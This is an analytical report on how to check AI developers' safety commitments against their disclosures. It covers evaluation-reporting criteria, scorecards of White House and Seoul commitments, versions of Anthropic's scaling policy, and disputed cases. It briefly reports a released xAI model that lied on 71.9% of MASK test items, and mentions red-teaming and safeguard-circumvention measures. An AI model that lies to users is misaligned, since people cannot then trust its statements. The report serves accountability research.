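Each criterion has a minimum, worth half a point, and a fuller standard worth one point. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and full credit also requires the number of runs. For the example question, the minimum is one question with an answer, with dangerous details blacked out if necessary, and full credit also requires stating whether the question is typical of the test. A developer can withhold sensitive details and still get credit if it gives them to an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and that party confirms the relevant point in the report.

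STREAM gives credit only for information in the report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that is in the benchmark's original paper if the system card leaves it out. McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place, which is reasonable, but a low STREAM score therefore doesn't show that the developer kept something secret. If a company described its biological tests in a separate risk report, it would lose points for facts it had published. An extracted record should therefore have one field for whether a fact is public and another for which document it is in.

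The standard also leaves out two important kinds of evidence, red-teaming and uplift studies. Uplift studies measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. The standard scores only the reporting, so a flawed test can get full marks if the developer describes it well enough for readers to see the flaws.

### Three reports from spring 2025

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the STREAM criteria to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have written them to the standard. They were also among the most detailed reports at the time. Some other companies had published nothing for their main models, or too little to compare.

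Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by at least one report, and eight of those were met fully. No single report came close to that total. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to ProtocolQA, a test of laboratory procedures, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk. For their best-documented tests, Anthropic's report met 11 of 23 and Google DeepMind's met 5 of 19. The differences within OpenAI's report are a reason to keep one record per test, because an average for the whole report would hide the weaker documentation.

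None of the three reports met the remaining seven criteria. None gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues suggest that security worries may explain some of these gaps. Security seems less likely to explain the last gap, because a company can usually state which scores would have changed its conclusion without helping anyone build a weapon. Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests but did not explain how the results would combine to determine the risk level.

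One of their examples shows how an accurate score can mislead. In the Virology Capabilities Test, models look for problems in laboratory work. OpenAI used a version with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, which suggests no progress. The test's makers recommend a harder version, where models must identify every correct choice. When they ran it, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. The easier version may have been unable to separate the two models. A schema with a field for "Virology Capabilities Test score" but none for the answer format would record 59% and 44% as two results for the same test, and a reader might conclude that o3 had got worse.

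Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models, so a reader could see improvement but not how capable the model was. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts from other publications. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests, and on the other three the difference was plausibly within the margin of error. These comparisons make the results look considerably more serious, although the one for the virology test favors the model, which took an easier version than the experts did.

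For the OpenAI and Anthropic reports, two analysts scored each test separately and wrote down their reasons. All three researchers then met to settle disagreements, by consensus where possible and by majority vote in a few cases. Only one analyst initially scored the Gemini report because time was short. The team sent its findings to the companies and considered their objections before finalising the scores.

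The procedure is careful, but Reed and colleagues don't report how often the two analysts agreed before they met. All three had helped write STREAM, so they probably agreed more than outsiders would. McCaslin and colleagues had clarified the standard's wording after five people tried a draft on two reports, but Reed and colleagues still found some subjective judgement unavoidable.

Anyone repeating the exercise should publish an agreement figure, preferably one that allows for chance. Cohen's kappa is a common choice:

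kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two analysts agree on 80% of criteria, and each marks 60% of them as unmet. They would agree 52% of the time by chance (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so kappa is 0.28 ÷ 0.48, or 0.58, which is much less impressive than 80%. Two reviewers who sorted recommendations from the research literature for *Evaluation Cards* reached kappas between 0.865 and 0.895 on questions with a single answer.

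The findings are more than a year old, and three reports are too few to characterise an industry. Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and recommended repeating the comparison on newer ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) is a slightly later comparison that doesn't use STREAM. One entry lists a company's cyberattack tests, such as 23 private hacking challenges and simulated networks of 25 to 50 computers. It also lists the tools available to the model and the types of score, with page numbers in the system card. The page numbers make the entry easy to check, but without fixed criteria it is harder to see what the company left out.

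Official guidance asks for much the same information as STREAM, though in less detail. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model configuration and the uncertainty. NIST, the US federal standards agency, took comments until 31 March 2026 on draft practices for automated benchmark tests. If developers adopt these practices, the settings now missing from most records should become easier to find.

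### Marking reported, estimated and missing values

When a record includes scores from several sources, each value needs a label showing its status, such as "estimated". *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) shows both the benefit of labelling values and how the labels can go wrong. It collects seven indicators of capability, safety and openness for each of ten models, including GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In the main table, a dagger marks 13 of the 70 values as estimated.

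A second table labels the status of the same 70 values in words, and its labels don't match the daggers in the main table. It lists 27 values as estimated and five as mixed, meaning they combine reported and estimated figures. All 13 values with daggers are among these 32, but the other 19 have no dagger. One of them is GPT-5.3's resistance to 100 attempts at getting past its safeguards, which the main table gives as 0.40. Ulurmak and Kurban explain that the two sets of labels are distinct, but someone who copied only the main table would record 0.40 as a published result.

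The marks also get lost in calculations. The core safety score for DeepSeek V3.2, 0.498, is an average of four values. Two of them have daggers, but the average has none, even though the table's note requires one. It is safer to store each value's status in its own column and have a program label any result calculated from an estimate as an estimate too.

Some values from this section would look like this:

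| Item | Value | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 on BrowseComp | 74.01% | reported, first-party | corrected system card |
| Number of correct answers behind that score | 937 | estimated | 74.01% of 1,266 questions |
| o3 on the virology test, harder version | 44% | reported, third-party | the test's makers |
| Human expert scores in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report | null | missing | reviewers read the report and found none |

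The last row should stay null because Google DeepMind didn't include expert scores. Reed and colleagues found those scores elsewhere, and they help a reader interpret Gemini's results, so they belong in a separate row with their own source.

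## Turning commitments into statements that can be checked

Someone has to define what would count as breaking a commitment before even a complete record of test results can show that a developer broke it. Companies seldom do this themselves. They write commitments as prose, and a single sentence may contain several duties, a condition and an escape clause.

### The parts of a promise

A checker can copy out the sentence that states the commitment and answer seven questions about it: who is bound, what triggers the duty, what they must do, to what standard, by when, with what exceptions, and what public evidence would show that they did it. The checker should write down the answers before looking at the company's conduct, because it is easy to read a loose phrase to fit what one already knows. If the text doesn't answer a question, the checker should mark any answer they supply as their own.

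Two promises show how much the answers can vary. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, requires the company to regularly publish Risk Reports, which describe the dangers of its models and its reasons for going ahead despite them. In the 2023 White House commitments, companies pledged to cooperate on helping people recognise AI-generated sound and images.

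| Part | Anthropic's Risk Reports | White House pledge on AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Anthropic | every company that signed |
| Trigger | none, the duty recurs | none stated |
| Action | publish a Risk Report | work with industry peers and standards bodies |
| Standard | a list of required contents; information no more than 30 days old | "towards developing a technical framework" |
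| Deadline | every 3–6 months | none |
| Exceptions | redactions for legal, commercial, safety or privacy reasons | "as appropriate" |
| Public evidence | the dated report | not specified |

Anthropic's promise converts easily into yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company published a report within six months of the last one. Anthropic (2026) linked to the first Risk Report in its announcement of 24 February. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) dates the second to 14 August, 171 days later and ten days inside the limit. Another question is whether the coverage date, the day as of which the report describes the company's models, was at most 30 days before publication. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives the coverage date as 15 July, exactly 30 days before. Both count as "met", but publication one day later would have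 changed the second result, so a time-stamped copy is worth keeping. The third report is due by 14 February 2027.

Even this promise needs interpretation. Taken literally, "every 3-6 months" would forbid a report after two months, which can't be the intention. It seems sensible to treat six months as the deadline and ignore the three-month minimum.

A developer can publish a report on time even if the report is poor. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February report didn't adequately support its argument that the risk from models automating research was very low. This doesn't change the verdict on the reporting duty, because Anthropic promised to publish its reasoning, and its policy lets its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. METR's finding should be recorded in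 a separate field as a third-party judgement of quality.

Deadlines are harder to check when they run from an event that only the developer knows about. Anthropic must also publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than any it has publicly analysed. The August report disclosed an unreleased system, Model 2, that is more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Unless Anthropic gives the date on which it judged Model 2 to be riskier, an outsider can't tell whether any analysis was on time, so the verdict has to be "no public evidence either way".

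Sometimes it isn't clear whether a commitment's trigger has been met. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which the company said it had met this threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. But in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before, Anthropic put that model below the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The review requirement depends on the models in the report, so on a literal reading the filing alone doesn't trigger it. A checker who recorded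 only the filing could accuse Anthropic of skipping a review that wasn't yet required.

The White House pledge is much harder to check. "Towards developing" means that a company never has to finish, and "as appropriate" lets it decide that no cooperation was needed, so it is hard to imagine a record that would prove a breach. Wang and colleagues still had to score it, and they gave Amazon the point for sitting on the steering committee of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry body that works on labelling where content came from. That is a fair reading, but a stricter checker could have required a contribution to a published standard. The entry should therefore read something like "met, if a seat on a standards body is enough", so that readers can distinguish the checker's test from the company's promise.

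Precise promises are also easier to break, so counting broken promises would reward vaguer companies. For example, a company that promises to report "as appropriate" rather than every six months can never be late. The simplest protection is to publish the blank parts of each commitment along with the verdicts, so that readers can see which companies made promises they could break.

### Eight commitments, thirty questions

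Wang and colleagues faced this problem across the whole White House text, which is three pages long and has no criteria for whether a company has done enough. They divided its eight commitments into 30 indicators, each tied to an excerpt from it.

| Commitment | Indicators | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 | external red-teaming |
| Information sharing | 4 | sharing with government |
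| Model weight security | 3 | a program to detect insider threats |
| Third-party reporting | 2 | bounties, contests or prizes |
| Watermarking and provenance | 4 | watermarking for audio |
| Public reporting | 7 | the model's limitations |
| Research on societal risks | 4 | empowering trust and safety teams |
| Society's greatest challenges | 3 | educating students and workers |

How the commitments are divided into indicators affects a company's total, because each indicator counts equally. Public reporting makes up 23% of the total and third-party reporting 7%. The White House text doesn't rank one above the other, and the weights only reflect how many separable phrases the drafters happened to put in each paragraph.

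Using the original words kept the researchers from inventing duties, but they still had to decide what the words required. For some indicators, they did part of this in short notes. For example, sharing information with other companies counts only if it goes beyond what is already public, and a limitation counts only if it is specific to the model and not true of AI in general. They also wrote criteria for every indicator, which they developed during the scoring as disagreements came up (the two scorers had initially differed on about a quarter of the company-indicator pairs). This is practical, since nobody can foresee every case, but it risks fitting the test to the companies already read. Rescoring the earliest companies at the end guards against this with little extra work.

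**One phrase in detail.** The seventh commitment contains this list: "empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children". Trust and safety teams are the staff who deal with abuse of a company's products. The White House didn't define "empowering", and almost any company with such a team could say that it does this. Wang and colleagues award the point if a company passes both parts of a test:

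1. It explicitly identifies such a team.
2. Its documentation indicates that it gives the team adequate resources, authority to address potential risks, or both.

Each part adds something to the original commitment. The first requires the company to name the team publicly, though the commitment didn't require it to publish anything. A team can pass the second if it is well funded but has no power to stop a launch, or if it has that power but hardly any staff. The scorer also has to decide what counts as "adequate".

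Only two of the 16 companies, Google and Inflection, got the point. Their documents described trust and safety checks before a model's launch, and teams with authority to use a full range of tools against malicious actors. Adobe had written about creating an AI ethics engineering team and some of its work, but the scorers found no clear evidence that the company empowered its trust and safety staff. Amazon had described training its employees in fairness and privacy, which is different from empowering a trust and safety team. Adobe would probably have passed a test that required only a mention of a team of this general kind, and Inflection might have failed one that required the power to block a release. The test is reasonable, but the result depends as much on its wording as on the companies.

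Dividing the commitment into indicators also left parts of it out. The sentence's fifth item, working to manage AI's risks proactively, has no indicator, presumably because nobody could say what would count. Research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination has no indicator either, although it is in the commitment's title. Adobe does research on AI fairness, which fits that title, but got no credit for it because Wang and colleagues didn't consider it AI safety research. Marking every phrase in the original text that no indicator covers is a useful check on any rubric.

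Wang and colleagues give three reasons for using binary scores. They wanted to break each commitment into separate parts that someone could judge from the evidence. Narrow criteria also make the initial scores less subjective. Finally, scorers can concentrate on the single boundary between 0 and 1 instead of arguing over whether something deserves a 2 or a 3.

The scorers accept the objection that binary scores discard information. Amazon described several rounds of red-teaming on safety, security, privacy, accuracy and fairness, but got a zero for coverage of risks because the scorers found no evidence that it had tested for self-replication or for the effects of models using tools. Adobe, for which they found nothing relevant, got the same zero. Binary scoring can also favour a company. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although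 end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scorers' rule was to credit constructive steps even when a company also did things that worked against them.

Wang and colleagues reply that many small indicators can add up to a more detailed score, and that anyone can rescore the companies from the published evidence. The second argument is more convincing. More indicators don't help when a single indicator combines five risks, as the one on red-teaming coverage does. But they published a written justification, with its source, for each score, and reading the justifications makes those two zeros easy to tell apart. Binary scores therefore seem better for checking promises, as long as the reasons are published with them.

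### Grading what a safety framework promises

A safety framework contains dozens of promises, and researchers can grade its text without looking at the company's conduct. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) did this for 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management. Their 65 criteria come from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, not from the companies' own promises, so the grades measure how far a framework falls short of an outside standard.

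One criterion is whether the framework states the most risk the company will accept in each domain, such as a number of deaths for biological weapons or an amount of economic damage for cyberattacks. Scorers gave each framework 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A score of 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the subject, and 50% means it covers the subject moderately well but with important gaps. Firm wording ("we will") scores higher than discretionary wording ("we may consider"). For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, the team published the score with supporting quotations, its reasoning and a suggested improvement. One researcher did the initial scoring for three of the four assessment areas, and another did it for the fourth, governance. Two more researchers then reviewed everything for consistency.

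The overall scores range from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with OpenAI at 33%. The "best of all" column below shows the score a company would get if it copied the highest-scoring framework for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best of all |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
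| Overall | 18% | 54% |

The low scores aren't surprising given the standard, as Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between the two columns is more informative, because each promise behind the right-hand column has already been made by at least one AI company. SaferAI helped G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, write its framework, which came third with 24%. The researchers disclose this, and sceptical readers can use the published quotations to check G42's scores first.

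The quotations also show which promises could be checked later. Microsoft's framework commits it to re-evaluating models at least every six months, so missing that deadline would be a breach. Google DeepMind's safety cases (its written arguments that a model is safe enough) "may be updated if deemed necessary", a promise it can't break whether or not it updates them.

A high grade for a commitment is not evidence that the company kept it. Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 75% for its commitment to publish risk information, and no company scored higher. They also report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The record should include both the grade, which assesses the promise, and the missing model card, which is evidence about whether xAI kept it.

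This difference probably explains why ratings of the same companies disagree. Stelling and colleagues score Meta at 21% and Google DeepMind at 20%. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers what companies do, gives Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Averaging the two ratings would be a mistake, because a company that broke a firm promise could get the same middling score as one that kept a vague promise.

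### Which version was in force

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published the final version of its framework that August. The February draft had specific capability thresholds, and Stelling and colleagues note that Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattack skills. The final version had no such thresholds. Checkers who use the August text would miss this, but to use the February text they would have to decide whether a draft is binding. The safest entry gives the version, whether it was a draft, and the date of the release.

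Anthropic's first year under its policy shows why conduct has to be tested against the version in force at the time. Version 1.0 required the company to evaluate its models at set intervals, and Anthropic later disclosed that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after a three-month interval ended. Version 2.0, in October 2024, extended the interval to six months, which the company said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. The evaluations would have been early under version 2.0, but version 1.0 applied, so the verdict is "not met". Anthropic considered the risk minimal, and the delay was probably harmless, but that affects how serious the breach was, not whether it occurred.

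The policy version also affects which models the August Risk Report had to cover. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a report had to cover every model publicly deployed at the time of publication. Version 3.4 requires only those deployed by the coverage date. If Anthropic had released a model between 15 July and 14 August, leaving it out would have broken the earlier rule but not the later one. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August includes this change in a section on policy changes since the previous report, so the checker has much less searching to do.

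Developers can also change their thresholds. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. That judgement addresses the threshold as Anthropic has worded it since May 2026. In version 3.0, from February, the threshold was whether a model could "significantly help" a moderately resourced team with expert backing. A model that can't replace an expert may still help one a great deal, so the same test results could lead to a different verdict under the February wording.

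**The February 2026 revision.** Version 3.0 replaced the promise to pause with a set of conditional promises.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless" safeguards keep the risk acceptable | on its recommendations for the whole industry, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
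| When Anthropic must delay | whenever its own safeguards fall short | when it has a clear lead, or when all its relevant competitors have strong safeguards and it doesn't |
| Future safety work | safeguards required at each capability level | a published roadmap of "public goals" that are "not hard commitments" |

The old wording comes from the passage Stelling and colleagues quote. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the promise to pause dates to the first version of the policy.

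Anthropic's main reason is that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others with weaker safeguards carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Anthropic also says that governments have acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that it might be unable to meet the highest security requirements alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes protection against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to comply with, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

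Another reason Anthropic gives is that it was much harder than expected to tell when a model had reached the capability that triggered the old policy's stricter safeguards. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory study gave ambiguous results. Such studies also take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. An outside checker is unlikely to be able to tell whether a threshold has been crossed if the company itself can't.

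The new conditions are no easier to check. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about what its competitors are building and how well they protect it. Much of that evidence would be private, and some would belong to other companies. An outsider will probably have to record "not yet triggered" or "no public evidence" for years, whatever Anthropic does.

Critics and defenders disagree about what the revision shows. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi objects that the new policy has soft commitments and aspirational goals but no hard commitments. That is too strong given the policy's firm, dated duty to publish Risk Reports, but it is fairer as a description of how binding the policy is. Anthropic can change the policy with its board's approval, after consulting the trust that helps oversee the company, and only has to publish the new text by the day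 it takes effect, so it could drop a duty just before it fell due. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people should judge each change on its merits and not presume that changing a policy is bad. A checker doesn't have to take a side as long as the record shows what changed and when.

**Recording a withdrawal.** The old promise should stay in the record with its exact wording, the dates it was in force, the status "withdrawn", the replacement text and the company's stated reasons. Deleting it would hide that Anthropic was bound by it until 24 February 2026. Marking it "not met" would also be wrong, because openly withdrawing a promise is different from breaking it while it applies. Conduct before that date should still be judged separately against the old text.

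Stelling and colleagues compared two versions each of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks and found that the wording of both had become weaker without clear justification. xAI's February version committed the company to notifying law enforcement immediately in certain cases, but the August version said "we may notify". Google DeepMind replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function". These changes may reflect simpler writing rather than weaker practice, but outsiders can't tell. Anthropic makes changes easier to track by publishing a dated list of versions and, for most of the recent ones, a marked-up comparison with the previous text. As of May 2026, the list had no such comparison for version 3.0, which was a complete rewrite.

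Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is a good model for the record because it archives former goals with their original wording and dates. One goal, set on 19 February 2026 with a target of 1 January 2027, was to find ways around the company's safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty program combined. Anthropic lists it as completed on 6 October and removed from the roadmap on 19 October. Someone who saw only the current roadmap might think the company had quietly dropped the goal. Readers of the archive can see that Anthropic reported completing it before removing it, although "completed" is the company's own assessment.

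A company can also do something it no longer promises to do. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Two days later, Anthropic's policy page still listed version 3.4 as current. That version lets the company pause whenever it sees fit, so the pause is consistent with the policy but doesn't restore the withdrawn promise. The pause belongs in the record as conduct, with its own date. If Anthropic has also said publicly what must happen before releases resume, that statement is a new commitment and needs its own seven answers.

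## Comparing disclosures with commitments: scorecards and disputed cases

A checker who has restated the promises as tests and collected the facts still needs a rule for turning each comparison into a verdict. This is difficult mostly because developers say nothing publicly about a large share of what they promised, and published scorecards treat the missing information differently.

### Choosing between the four verdicts

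A checker can ask these questions in order and stop at the first one that settles the matter:

1. Has the condition that triggers the promise occurred? If not, the verdict is "not yet triggered". If outsiders can't tell, it is "no public evidence either way".
2. Does public evidence show that the company did what it promised, by the deadline if there was one? Then the verdict is "met".
3. Does public evidence show that it didn't? Then the verdict is "not met".
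4. If there is no evidence in either direction, had the company promised to publish something? If so, and a thorough search after the deadline found nothing, the verdict is "not met". Otherwise it is "no public evidence either way".

Under this rule, publishing nothing counts against a developer only if it had promised to publish. Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments under its earlier name, Zhipu, had promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to June 2026, it still had none. The verdict is therefore "not met", whatever precautions Z.ai takes internally. If a company promised to limit which staff can access its model weights but has published nothing about those limits, the verdict is "no public evidence either way".

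The third question can be hard to answer even when the promise contains a number. xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying a model that lies more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later, Gallagher reports, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Unless the framework itself exempts coding models, the verdict should be "not met", since a company can't add an exception after the result is known. Gallagher also argues that the danger of losing control is, if anything, greater with models that act on their own, as coding models do.

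She gives the next release, Grok 4.1 Thinking, an "honesty rate" of 49% and describes it as just below the threshold. That makes sense only if 49% is the rate of lying. A program that used the label as written could calculate a 51% rate of lying and wrongly report a second breach.

### Scoring silence as zero

Wang and colleagues used a harsher rule in their study of the White House commitments. They gave a company zero on an indicator whenever they did not find sufficient public documentation, whatever the reason. The mean score was 53%, based on evidence up to 31 December 2024.

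| Score | Companies |
|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | Nvidia, Salesforce |
| 47% | Palantir |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 40% | Scale AI |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

Apple signed only in July 2024, so it had about five months to publish anything before the cut-off, while the others had at least fifteen.

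These percentages come from the study's indicator-by-indicator scores, which don't entirely match its text. The biggest discrepancy is in the average score for protecting model weights, which is 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. The version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings has the same mismatch. The two figures differ because of Palantir's score. The detailed scores credit Palantir with all three indicators on weight security, which brings the total across all companies to 11 points out of 48, or 22.9%. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points, which would make the total 8 out of 48, or 17%.

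The better figure to cite for weight security is 22.9%, which counts Palantir's three points, because the overall mean of 53.3% is correct only if those points are included. The figure needs a note, though, because the text also says that no company got full marks on weight security and that only Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk program, and both statements are wrong if Palantir's points stand. Weight security is the weakest of the eight commitments on either figure. Third-party reporting is the second weakest, at 34.4%, which is more surprising because a company that pays outsiders to report flaws has good reason to publicize it.

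**The case for the zeros.** Wang and colleagues argue that it is fair to judge the companies on what they disclose, because they made these promises publicly to the White House and say that they support transparency. Also, if silence did not lower a company's score, a company with weak practices would do best to publish nothing. Even the need to keep security measures secret does not fully excuse silence. At least one company satisfied each of the three indicators on weight security, so it must be possible to disclose something without helping an attacker. For example, a company can say that it has a program for detecting insider threats without explaining how the program works.

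Scorecards based on public disclosures can miss measures that companies have taken but not published. Outside the commitment on public reporting, the companies mostly hadn't promised to publish anything. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, a company might withhold details of its security to protect it, or might not be free to disclose what it has shared with a government or another company. For example, OpenAI got a zero for insider-threat detection. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) mentions "Insider-Risk programs" among the company's security teams, in a single sentence. The zero doesn't indicate whether OpenAI set these up after 2024 or had them all along.

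The zeros are a defensible measure of public accountability but poor evidence of broken promises. Of the study's 480 scores, 224 are zeros, and only 40 of those concern public reporting. Another 31 concern red-teaming, where the White House text also commits companies to some disclosure. The other 153, about two-thirds of the zeros, concern promises that a company could keep in private. Under the four-verdict rule, most of these would become "no public evidence either way".

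"Not yet triggered" would also be a better verdict for the eight companies without audio or image models, which passed all four watermarking items by default. Leaving out those 32 points lowers the overall result from 256 out of 480 (53%) to 224 out of 448 (50%).

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Some of the gap is built into the scoring, since one indicator gives credit for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, and most of the companies that passed it did so through their Frontier Model Forum membership. But that indicator is worth only 3.3 percentage points, so it explains little of the 34-point gap. The members are also mostly large companies that publish a great deal, which helps their scores because undisclosed information earns zero.

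Companies' own accounts also don't settle whether they kept their promises. Meta said it had fulfilled the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations. Wang and colleagues credited this under public reporting, but their test for information sharing required something beyond public disclosure. Whether Meta kept the commitment depends on whether "sharing" includes publishing, and the White House text doesn't define the word. Salesforce pointed to its program of rewards for people who report security flaws, but it got no point because it didn't say whether the program covered its AI systems, which it could clarify in one sentence.

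When a company has published nothing about a commitment, reviewers can also ask it directly. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier review by the journalist Melissa Heikkilä, who wrote to the seven original signatories a year after they signed and received six replies. Her method can reveal undisclosed practices, but the answers were brief and only as reliable as the companies giving them.

### Letter grades from two other scorecards

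The Midas Project (2025) announced its Seoul Commitment Tracker on 19 February 2025, nine days after the deadline for publishing safety frameworks. It found that ten of the 16 signatories, including Meta, Mistral AI and xAI, had not publicly met every part of the commitment. The highest grade was Anthropic's B-, and six companies got an F.

Here it is fair to count a missing document as a failure, because the companies had promised to publish one. Weak documents were harder to grade. Meta had published a framework shortly before the deadline, so it would have passed a check for publication alone. But that framework limited some security measures to what was "commercially practicable". Google said in its framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The graders had to decide whether a framework with such clauses keeps a promise to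 set limits, and the tracker's grades combine that opinion about quality with the simpler fact of publication.

The tracker's results also need a date. A company that published late has done what it promised but missed the deadline, so the record should keep "not met" for February 2025 and add the later publication date.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, takes a broader approach. The Summer 2026 edition of its index grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, safety benchmarks, outside research and news reports. They also emailed the companies a survey to fill gaps, and five replied. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best, with no fixed weights for the indicators. A company's grade in each domain is the average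 of the experts' grades, and its overall grade is the average of its domain grades.

| | White House study | Seoul tracker | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 16 | 16 | 9 |
| Subject | eight commitments, 30 indicators | the pledge to publish a safety framework | safety practices generally, 37 indicators |
| Evidence | companies' own public documents | published frameworks | public documents, journalism, benchmarks, a survey |
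| Evidence up to | December 2024 | February 2025 | June 2026 |
| Scale | 0 to 100% | letter grades | letter grades |
| Highest | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, B- | Anthropic, C+ |
| Lowest | Apple, 13% | six companies, F | DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI, F |

OpenAI's 83% in the first column and its C in the index are compatible because they use different standards. The White House study gives a point for each constructive step a company has documented. Reviewers for the index grade against an absolute standard of good practice, which the companies never promised to reach. Only a few of the index's indicators, such as the one on the Seoul pledges, measure adherence to a commitment. Others cover topics such as a company's military work or whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence.

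The index also treats missing information differently. It has no indicator for the security of model weights, because companies rarely disclose enough to compare. Wang and colleagues gave their lowest scores because of the same lack of information. Leaving the subject out avoids accusing anyone unfairly, but then poor security doesn't lower a company's grade. The index does count whether a company replies to the survey, so not replying can lower its grade directly.

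Small differences in the index's grades mean little. On its numerical scale, a C+ starts at 2.3 and a B- at 2.7. OpenAI scored 2.28, a C, and Anthropic scored 2.66, a C+, so they missed the next grade by 0.02 and 0.04 points. Individual reviewers' grades are confidential, so readers cannot check how far the experts disagreed. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral, which scored 0.33, is too large to come from rounding.

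The index is also not fully independent of other ratings. Its section on safety frameworks uses indicators and evidence from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their grading, although the index's own reviewers chose its grades. If the index and Stelling and colleagues both rate a framework poorly, their ratings are therefore not fully independent of each other.

In *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Axios highlighted the finding most relevant to commitments, which was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Because this finding is about changes to the pledges themselves, it may justify a lower grade, but it doesn't show that any of the four companies broke a pledge.

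### When did Google release Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on 25 March 2025, describing it as its most intelligent model, and published a model card about three weeks later. Under the White House commitments, Google had promised a report covering its safety evaluations for every significant new model release. Critics accused it of releasing the model without such a report.

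Google replied that the March version was "experimental", that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card once the model was generally available. The model became generally available in June, two months after Google published the card. So the verdict depends on what counts as a release and when the report was due.

| Reading of the promise | Verdict on 1 April 2025 | Verdict once the card was out |
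|---|---|---|
| Public access is a release, and the report is due the same day | not met | not met on time, fulfilled three weeks late |
| Public access is a release, and there is no deadline | no verdict yet, report outstanding | met |
| Only general availability is a release | not yet triggered | met early |

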